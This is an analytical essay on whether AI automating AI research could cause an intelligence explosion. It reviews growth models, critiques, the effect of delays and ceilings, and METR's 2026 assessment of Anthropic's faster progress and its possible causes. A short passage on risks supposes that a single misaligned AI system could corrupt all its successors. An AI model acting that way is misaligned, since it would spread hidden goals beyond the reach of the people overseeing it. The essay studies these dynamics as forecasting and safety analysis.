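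Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the ECI and estimate that research productivity would have to rise by at least 15% per ECI point for acceleration to sustain itself. They calculate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that productivity has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. By this rough estimate, the loop is not yet strong enough, though it has been getting stronger.

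In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their paper also warns that the loop might produce AI systems that are excellent at making AI training more efficient but not much better at other valuable work. Software efficiency would then rise hyperbolically while medicine, manufacturing and most of the economy changed at nearly their usual pace. A measured r above 1 would be good evidence for an explosion in whatever A measures, but weaker evidence for Vinge's or Good's much more general claims.

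### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The best-known philosophical critique is David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), which disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, an extraordinary claim for which Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom do not provide enough evidence. Chalmers, for example, assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design AI.

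Thorstad gives several reasons to expect that AI-run research would not keep accelerating. Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed. A process with many parts tends to move at the speed of the parts hardest to improve. Physical resources are finite. Decades of exponential growth in computing power have produced only linear gains in areas such as chess.

The first reason, that ideas become harder to find, is weaker than it looks because every estimate of r already accounts for it. For chips, r was about 5 even though ideas became much harder to find. Acceleration depends on whether the AI workforce would grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown it would, since two of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals for r include values below 1.

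His point about bottlenecks is stronger, and the compute studies have made it more precise but haven't settled it. Physical limits are certain to stop any explosion eventually, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must fall below 1 at some point, but enormous progress might still come first.

The chess comparison depends partly on the choice between Elo points and odds, but it also points to a real weakness in the derivation of the growth equation. If each doubling of software quality added only a fixed amount to the usefulness of an AI research team, effort would grow with the logarithm of A instead of in proportion to it. With β near 1, progress would then slow down however large λ was.

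Supporters of the model can answer that effort would keep pace with software even if AI researchers didn't get smarter. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many copies of the same researcher, which doubles E. This works only as long as more copies keep helping. Chan and colleagues concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, though they use the point to argue that gains in intelligence could matter more than the model assumes.

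## Allow for delays and limits in the feedback loop

The growth equation for fully automated research has no delays and no ceiling. In the equation, a better method enlarges the AI workforce immediately, and there is always another improvement to find. Real research has delays and probably a ceiling, and the delays affect the growth curve much earlier than a ceiling would.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

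The speed explosion that Chalmers described, in which successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Those round numbers come from later retellings such as Ord's. In Solomonoff's own version, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every four years while people do all the research, and every two years once there are as many AI researchers as human ones. The equations are

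dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac

where c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, x is the computing power per dollar, R is the rate of spending on AI, and a is a constant that sets the four-year doubling time. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. A tenth of that spending gives 11 years and a hundredth gives 21.5. Spending a hundred times less therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

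Solomonoff guessed that by 2025, $100 million would buy 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity around 2036, if somebody had worked out how to make the machines intelligent. He did not take the infinity literally, but expected a research community at least 100 times as large as before. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies such as the transistor.

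In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Hans Moravec (1999) tested how strong the feedback has to be to produce a singularity. In the main version of his model, people add to the world's knowledge at a constant rate, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition multiplies computer speed. Once computers contribute as much as people, speed reaches infinity after exactly one more of the doubling times seen when people worked alone. If that doubling time was two years, speed would reach infinity two years after computers matched the human contribution.

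Moravec considered this too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. The model still produced an infinity when speed rose only with the square of knowledge, but not when speed rose in direct proportion to knowledge.

The same threshold appears when we count generations of computers. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design and faster computers shorten later design times proportionally. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the design times are 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and the total grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they are 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many generations take about 3.3 years in total.

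### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then looked for growth only slightly faster than exponential. Multiplying the exponential equation by a logarithm gave a double exponential, which stays finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm made growth reach infinity at a finite date again.

Ord's August 2026 paper gives the general rule. Suppose capability grows at a speed that depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A), and that f(A) is always positive. Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb to infinity takes

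t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A = A₀ to A = ∞

Ord's "blow-up condition" is that this total is finite.

The equation dA/dt = A log A fails the condition, although its growth is faster than any exponential. Going from 10 to 100 takes 0.69 units of time, and going from 100 to 10,000 takes another 0.69. Every later squaring takes the same time, so A never reaches infinity. With dA/dt = A(log A)², each squaring takes half as long as the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

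Growth like A log A could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as the total rose. Kurzweil favoured the same form in his 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, partly because it never reaches infinity. But Ord concedes that the range between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity is narrow here. If ideas also get even slightly harder to find, growth can end up slower than exponential.

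A small change can also add a singularity to a model that lacks one. Sandberg points out that in Kurzweil's double-exponential model, resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of how much knowledge grows. If more knowledge also brought more resources, the model would have a finite-time singularity.

### Why the rounds have to get shorter

Ord's second result makes this in-between kind of growth much more likely. AI systems improve in steps, because developers need time to build a better system with the current one, and the better one can't contribute until it is built. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, the time it takes to cross the gap.

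If every round of improvement takes the same time, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains are. A singularity requires the time per round to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

The table compares two imaginary loops that both start with a capability of 2 and a six-month round. In the first, capability squares every round, but the rounds never get shorter. In the second, capability rises by only 1 per round, but each round takes half as long as the last.

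| Round | Fixed rounds: end of round | Capability (squares) | Halving rounds: end of round | Capability (adds 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | 4 | Month 6 | 3 |
| 2 | Month 12 | 16 | Month 9 | 4 |
| 3 | Month 18 | 256 | Month 10.5 | 5 |
| 4 | Month 24 | 65,536 | Month 11.25 | 6 |
| 10 | Month 60 | A number with 309 digits | Month 11.99 | 12 |
| Infinitely many | Never | Always finite | Month 12 | Infinite |

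The total time is finite if each round is half as long as the last, or even just 10% shorter. If the rounds take 6 months, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, the total grows without limit, although the first million would take only about seven years. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the rounds take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity, so larger gains can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly.

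A shrinking doubling time is therefore weaker evidence for a singularity than it seems. In the loop with fixed six-month rounds, capability doubles once in the first round, twice in the second and four times in the third, so the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then 1.5. This is double exponential growth. The doubling time keeps halving but never reaches zero, so capability remains finite at any date.

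The table also shows that calling something a "singularity" tells us little about the size of the changes. Less than nine hours before it reaches infinity, the halving loop has a capability of only 12. If its rounds stopped shrinking at one day, it would gain only one point a day. The loop that never reaches infinity would be far more disruptive.

### What a three-month delay does

Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a continuous equation. In it, progress today depends on the AI workforce at an earlier time, because an improvement helps with research only after developers have trained and deployed a new system. They proved that any fixed delay removes the singularity, however large the returns parameter r is.

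Suppose the delay is three months. The AI systems that will do the research over the next three months already exist, or will come from improvements already made, so their total contribution is finite. As long as ideas keep getting harder to find, capability can rise only by a finite amount in those three months. The same argument applies to every later three-month period.

Growth can still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of capability eventually grows by a factor of r over each delay. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles in a little over six months. Far along the curve, a millionfold improvement would become a trillionfold one in that time.

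The delay also slows early growth. Without a delay, the equation reaches infinity after about 17 months at the starting pace Li and colleagues use, and capability has risen more than 370-fold by month 15. With a three-month delay and constant capability before the start, capability has risen only about eightfold by month 15, slightly less than if it had doubled every 4.5 months. The delayed curve overtakes that exponential only around month 21.

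The theorem doesn't cover systems that also have instantaneous feedback, and it assumes that the delay never changes. Ord shows that a singularity would be possible again if AI systems kept shortening the delay towards zero.

### What sets the generation time

AI can improve AI in several ways, with very different generation times. In the table, the times for scaffolds, pretraining and lithography come from Ord, and the others are rough.

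| Loop | Time for one round | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work | Seconds | Faster models |
| Running an experiment | Hours to weeks | Smaller experiments that predict large-scale results |
| Pretraining a better model | Months | More efficient training, more chips, or updating an old model instead of starting again |
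| Designing and producing a new chip | Years | Automated design and testing |
| Building a chip factory | Years | Faster construction and more automation |
| Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on chips | Decades | Automated research into manufacturing |

The fastest feedback loop, in which an agent redesigns its own scaffold, is probably the least powerful. The agent could do this thousands of times a day, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The delay from pretraining matters more for a software intelligence explosion.

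Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms could keep shortening both training runs and experiments. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. If a company used all of that gain to finish sooner, a 100-day training run would take 33 days after one year and 11 after two, but the resulting model would perform no better. A company that wants a much better model has to use some of the gain to improve it, which leaves less for shortening the run.

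A follow-up, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates how much retraining would slow an explosion. With training runs initially lasting 100 days, the explosion would take about three times as long as without retraining, and more than 10 months under all but very extreme assumptions. With 30-day runs, it would take about twice as long, and usually more than 7 months. The note concludes that progress would still accelerate.

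This is compatible with Ord's result, because progress can accelerate for a long time without reaching infinity. The disagreement is over how far training times can fall. The note's theoretical analysis assumes that training runs gradually get shorter as the explosion approaches, while Ord expects each loop to reach a minimum time. Such a minimum seems very likely eventually, but nobody knows whether the minimum for training a better model is a month, a day or an hour.

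Feedback loops that depend on the physical world probably have longer minimum delays. Sandberg (2018) found that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed, but communication and sensing already operate at theirs, so faster processing would not make signals travel faster.

### Ceilings

A ceiling limits how capable AI can become, and a minimum generation time limits how quickly it can improve. In the equation without delays, a high ceiling hardly changes the timetable. With r = 1.39, capability passes a millionfold improvement a little over two days before it becomes infinite, and a 10^16-fold improvement about 25 seconds before. No company could train and deploy new systems that quickly, so delays would slow growth long before capability reached such a ceiling.

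The ultimate physical limits are also very far off. According to Sandberg, physics allows a system with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre to store at most about 10^43 bits. The speed of light limits expansion into space, so the reachable volume grows only with the cube of time. That rules out endless exponential growth in physical resources, but it does not affect the next few decades.

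Lower limits could matter much sooner. Ord notes that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of its chips. A system could also become too large and complex to keep improving. Even perfect reasoning would not remove the need for experiments or make chaotic events predictable.

Forethought guesses that once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching a ceiling. Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this rise equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Forethought's model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. Sandberg warns that gains from algorithms are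 hard to predict or limit.

Data may limit some skills more than others. Forethought examined possible data bottlenecks and doubts that they would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating. One is that AI might need millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. Ord has the narrower concern that existing data contain little about skills people can't put into words, or about the context in which people work. An AI system could therefore become very good at AI research and remain mediocre at jobs that depend on such knowledge.

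Energy mainly limits how many chips companies can run. Genewein and colleagues split the yearly growth in effective compute into a 2.5-fold rise in hardware investment, a 1.5-fold rise in computing per dollar and a threefold improvement in algorithms. If power shortages stopped investment from growing, the other two factors would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year. A purely software-driven explosion could, in principle, run on the existing electricity supply.

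Innovations can raise the limits on growth, but they may have to come at ever shorter intervals. Sandberg describes a model of growing cities in which growth would collapse for lack of resources unless an innovation relaxed the limit. Each innovation allows more super-exponential growth, which reaches the next limit sooner. Even if there is always another innovation to find, people or machines may not find it in time.

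### Ord's phases

Putting a minimum generation time and a ceiling together gives a curve with four phases.

| Phase | What drives it | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Human-speed exponential | People do the research | Constant |
| Acceleration | AI takes over more research and rounds get shorter | Shrinks |
| Machine-speed exponential | AI does the research and rounds can't get any shorter | Constant, but much shorter than before |
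| Levelling off | Capability approaches a ceiling | Lengthens until doublings stop |

Suppose that capability doubles every round, that the first round takes three months, and that each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, capability would become infinite at month 30, which is the singularity. With the minimum, capability follows the same path for about 20 months, growing about 2,000-fold, and then doubles every month. By month 30 it has grown about a millionfold. During the first 20 months, nobody could tell from measurements of capability alone that the singularity would never come.

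The third phase depends on each round multiplying capability by a similar factor. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't prove it. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear once the rounds reached their minimum length. A ceiling could also take effect before then, and the machine-speed exponential would never occur.

### Why a faster curve can be dangerous without changing shape

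If AI only made research ten times as fast, progress would follow A(10t) instead of A(t). Exponential progress would still be exponential, but algorithms that used to become three times as efficient each year would become 59,000 times as efficient each year. Ord warns that this would bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond. By the end of a 12-month safety study, the systems it examined might be long out of use. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive lead, and a single misaligned AI system could corrupt all its successors.

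Solomonoff imagined a century's advances, from relativity and cars to lasers and digital computers, arriving in a single year. He hoped that intelligent machines could explain each new technology to people and help predict its effects. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that proved impossible to explain.

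## Find out what caused the recent speed-up

AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and at Anthropic it seems to have sped up again since October 2025. How long a faster pace lasts depends on what caused it. If a company sped up by increasing its chip purchases faster, its pace should fall back when it can no longer afford to. If the cause is a new training method, the pace should fall back once developers have made most of the gains it offers. But if AI systems are doing more of the research, each better system could speed up work on the next, and progress could keep accelerating without any other change.

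Even a speed-up from AI labour can fade. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that steady progress used to require a research workforce that doubled every year. Progress at twice the pace uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the workforce now has to double every six months. If hiring still doubles it only once a year, AI has to provide the second doubling each year. An AI tool that tripled everyone's output and then stopped improving would speed up progress for a while, but then the old pace would return.

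### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

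METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It dated unreleased models by the day they became available to most employees, which put them on the same timeline as public ones. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement is that progress is about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3. This applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

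With only the public models, Mowshowitz writes, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at the old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so scores near the maximum are becoming less useful for comparing models.

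Readers can't check most of the case because Anthropic redacted so much of it. According to METR, the company said it did this to avoid helping other developers accelerate. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

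An episode from August shows how much the public version can leave out. Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

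So a speed-up at Anthropic is likely, but the public evidence for its size is weak. METR had no financial stake in a high number and saw more than it could publish, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes both a barely noticeable change and almost three years of progress in one year.

### More chips, money and people

Compute can explain an acceleration only if it has started growing faster than before. If fourfold growth a year used to produce steady progress, it should still do so. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration.

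In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR did not rule out compute for experiments as a cause of the speed-up. Using a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he estimates that if Anthropic's researchers had twice as much of this compute as the earlier trend implied, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with no extra help from AI. He considers such an increase in compute extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He expects experimental compute to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as AI labour does.

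This is a serious gap in the public case, though AI may still have contributed. According to Tadepalli, the company shifted chips to experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive. If so, both causes contributed to the speed-up, but AI can keep improving after the company has run out of chips to shift. A company that started from OpenAI's reported split in 2024, with a quarter of this compute going to research, could double that share only twice before it had nothing left for training.

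Hiring is a less likely explanation. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) leaves open the possibility that hiring sped up significantly, but Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) doubts that any amount of hiring could have doubled Anthropic's pace. New researchers need training and management, and they compete for the same chips.

Money limits how long compute can keep growing even at its existing rate. Genewein and colleagues report that investment in hardware rises 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a company investing $20 billion a year would need to invest about $2 trillion a year five years later, which no company has ever done. If investment stopped rising and compute grew only because chips got cheaper, compute would double about every twenty months instead of about every six. A shortage of electricity could slow the growth sooner.

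Anthropic may also raise more money. Chan and Huamani wrote in early November that it was preparing for what could be the biggest initial public offering ever. If the company buys chips faster in 2027 as a result, it will be harder to tell how much of any further acceleration comes from AI.

### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) could have sped up progress even if total compute grew no faster than before. Developers used little RL on language models at first, so for a while they could increase it much faster than their budgets grew. Suppose a company starts by using 1% of its training compute for RL, then increases that amount 40-fold a year while total compute grows fourfold. RL's share rises tenfold a year, reaching 10% after one year and 100% after two. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute, and the extra boost to progress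 ends.

Models keep the ability they gain during a temporary speed-up. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about eleven times as long as they would otherwise have been. That is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old pace. If the doubling time then returned to seven months, the curve would run parallel to the old trend but above it.

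The forecast that progress would return to its older pace in 2026 or 2027 rests on this account. The forecast has a year left, so it hasn't failed, but for the account to hold, RL must already have been speeding up progress for more than two years. Either developers had more room to scale up RL than the argument assumed, or something else is now causing the faster pace.

In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that the speed-up at Anthropic has the same explanation, with large-scale RL arriving a year later than at OpenAI. On Epoch AI's public index, progress at the frontier became about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic had no speed-up that year, but had one of about the same size in late 2025. The index therefore shows one speed-up at each company rather than two across the whole frontier.

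This would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers. The wider comparison includes OpenAI's earlier acceleration, which makes the older pace look faster and the recent change smaller. It also weakens the case that Anthropic's acceleration is a second one for the industry, which continued super-exponential growth would require.

METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, though Anthropic redacted the details. But it attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI, so in its view the cause changed while the pace stayed high. OpenAI's record also doesn't fully fit nostalgebraist's explanation. If gains from RL run out quickly, progress at OpenAI should have slowed first, yet nostalgebraist describes OpenAI's trend as roughly straight since the break. A gain that lasts this long is hard to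 distinguish from a permanent change of pace.

### AI doing more of the research

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this estimate. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

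If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra points out that progress comes from both training compute and better software, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for the entire speed-up. If each used to contribute half, software progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

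Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments stays on trend, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of research labour. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. The tenfold increase is in the work each person does in a day, which is worth more than ten times as many people.

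The table applies this reasoning to the rest of METR's range. It assumes that training compute and software previously contributed equally, and it leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour needed if compute for experiments is on trend | Labour needed if it is twice the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
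| 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times as fast | 7.8 times | 3.9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast | 25 times | 12.5 times |

A small change in the headline figure greatly changes how much AI must be helping researchers. If the figure is 1.4, a useful coding assistant and extra compute for experiments might be enough to explain it, but a figure of 3 would mean that AI had transformed their work.

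### How much faster researchers actually work

Direct measurements of how much AI helps cover nearly the whole range in the table. The highest figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their own work. By October 2026 the reported speed-up had reached 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

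Tadepalli had earlier taken a sevenfold speed-up as given. In the model he used, a company with that much help from AI would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the company's frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. From their answers and the same assumptions, Tadepalli calculates a speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

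OpenAI's survey question compares new AI with older AI, so it leaves out whatever researchers had already gained from GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's polls invite people to compare their work with working without AI. OpenAI's comparison may be more relevant to explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025. People answering either survey also tend to think of the tasks where AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote his analysis of METR's findings in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a week without AI, but he doesn't believe that all his work goes five times as fast. He accepts that the true gain at Anthropic was probably larger than 1.3.

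Multiplying his 1.24 for extra experiments by 1.1 for AI labour gives about 1.4. That matches METR's result for all developers but is well below its central figure of 1.9. The low estimates of AI's contribution are therefore plausible if the acceleration was modest, but much less so if METR's central figure is right.

A speed-up is easier to measure in code than in research. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. The rise began in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of just suggesting it, and steepened in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that it still implies a more than twofold increase in a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the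 old. Others at METR disagree.

Faster work can also be less valuable. In discussing a survey of AI use, METR (2026) explains that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does well but that were not worth doing before. They finish those tasks quickly, so their reported speed rises more than the value of what they produce. A measure of speed can also understate the benefit of AI, because it misses valuable tasks that AI makes feasible and that nobody would have attempted without it.

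METR had already found that people misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. In its 2025 trial, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they thought the tools made them faster. METR (2025) described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it is now mainly of historical interest. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a follow-up suggested that newer models speed developers up materially.

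The follow-up also showed why such trials have become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to risk doing it unaided. The trial therefore left out some of the work where AI helps most, and probably underestimated the gain. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time it takes to finish a task no longer measures how much work it took.

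Tadepalli argues that Google DeepMind has caught up on public benchmarks, even though people widely believed that its internal models were weaker than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the research ability of a company's internal models determined how fast it progressed, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is indirect but reasonable evidence against one company gaining a runaway lead. It is weaker evidence against AI speeding up research in general, since DeepMind has plenty of chips and nobody outside knows how good its internal models are.

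### What the speed-up implies about an explosion

METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tadepalli summarizes a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which used METR's findings to estimate a 35 to 65% chance that by the end of 2027, AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

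Davidson, who has helped to develop much of the theory of intelligence explosions, distinguishes two claims. He thinks the assessment strongly supports the first, that AI will soon do all AI research, because AI is already speeding up research much more than he had expected. The second is that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of chips. He has become only moderately more confident of this. He divides the feedback loop into three links.

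| Link in the loop | What Davidson takes from the assessment |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour adds up to more total research effort | Slightly stronger, but a shortage of compute could still hold progress back later |
| More research effort produces better AI | A bit stronger |

The first link looks stronger because research labour seems to have risen very fast while the AECI rose by only about two years' worth of progress. The third link also looks stronger because some recent progress, such as from RL, came more easily than expected. Davidson notes that these two trade off. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has to conclude that progress responds more strongly to ordinary research effort, unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster than usual.

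The middle link has the weakest evidence, and the outcome depends heavily on it. A twofold speed-up without faster growth in training compute counts against the extreme view that extra labour is useless without extra chips. It doesn't test the more moderate view that chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. In the first version of his note, on November 12, Davidson wrote that growth in compute had not accelerated and that this ruled out strong bottleneck views. Six days later he narrowed the claim to *training* compute and the most extreme view. The correction matters because, if compute is a bottleneck, a company would need extra compute for experiments in order to speed up.

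Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but isn't overwhelming, and that "it could still go either way". Tadepalli adds that METR's findings concern only AI that gets better at AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly doubt that such AI would quickly become excellent at everything else, and METR didn't measure anything relevant to that question.

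Reactions to the assessment also depended on what people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised by a factor of two and made only minor changes to his forecasts.

### Data that would separate the causes

The three explanations predict different things about the past two years and about the next two.

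| Cause | What the records should show | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| More chips, money or staff | These grew faster than usual before progress sped up | The pace falls back when their growth does |
| Reinforcement learning | Its share of training compute rose steeply, and each company sped up once, soon after scaling it up | The pace falls back when the share can't rise much further |
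| AI labour | Teams with better AI make more progress using the same chips and staff | The pace rises with each better model, unless something else becomes a bottleneck |

Companies already have most of the records needed for the middle column. A quarterly account of how much compute went to pretraining, RL and experiments would show whether Tadepalli or nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track this distribution, the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of the research budget that goes to capital instead of labour. It suggests confidential reports to governments, perhaps published only as industry-wide totals, which could address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors. But totals would hide the differences between companies that nostalgebraist's argument relies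 on, so someone would need to see each company's figures.

No single measure would be enough. If spending on chips rises relative to spending on staff, AI could be replacing researchers, or the company could just have bought more chips. Data on headcount and how researchers spend their time would help distinguish the two.

Timing would also help identify the cause. If it is AI labour, progress should speed up some months after a better model becomes available inside a company, once researchers have used it and their improvements have reached a finished model. If it is RL, progress should speed up after the company scales up RL. With only a handful of models a year from each company, either pattern could arise by chance, so this test needs data from several companies.

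A company could get a much clearer answer by running an experiment. It could randomly select some research teams to stay on last year's model for two months, while giving every team the same compute. Assigning whole teams would avoid the problem in METR's follow-up, where developers chose which work to include. The result would still be imperfect, because teams share code and ideas, and two months may be too short for better research to produce a better model. The experiment would also slow the company's progress somewhat, which may be why such trials are rare.

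Survey questions about trade-offs are an easier substitute. Asking researchers how much compute or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the latest model makes them compare AI with something whose value they know. If Anthropic asked its staff the same question as OpenAI, with the same older model as the baseline, we could tell how much of the gap between 12 and 1.3 comes from differences between the companies and how much from the wording.
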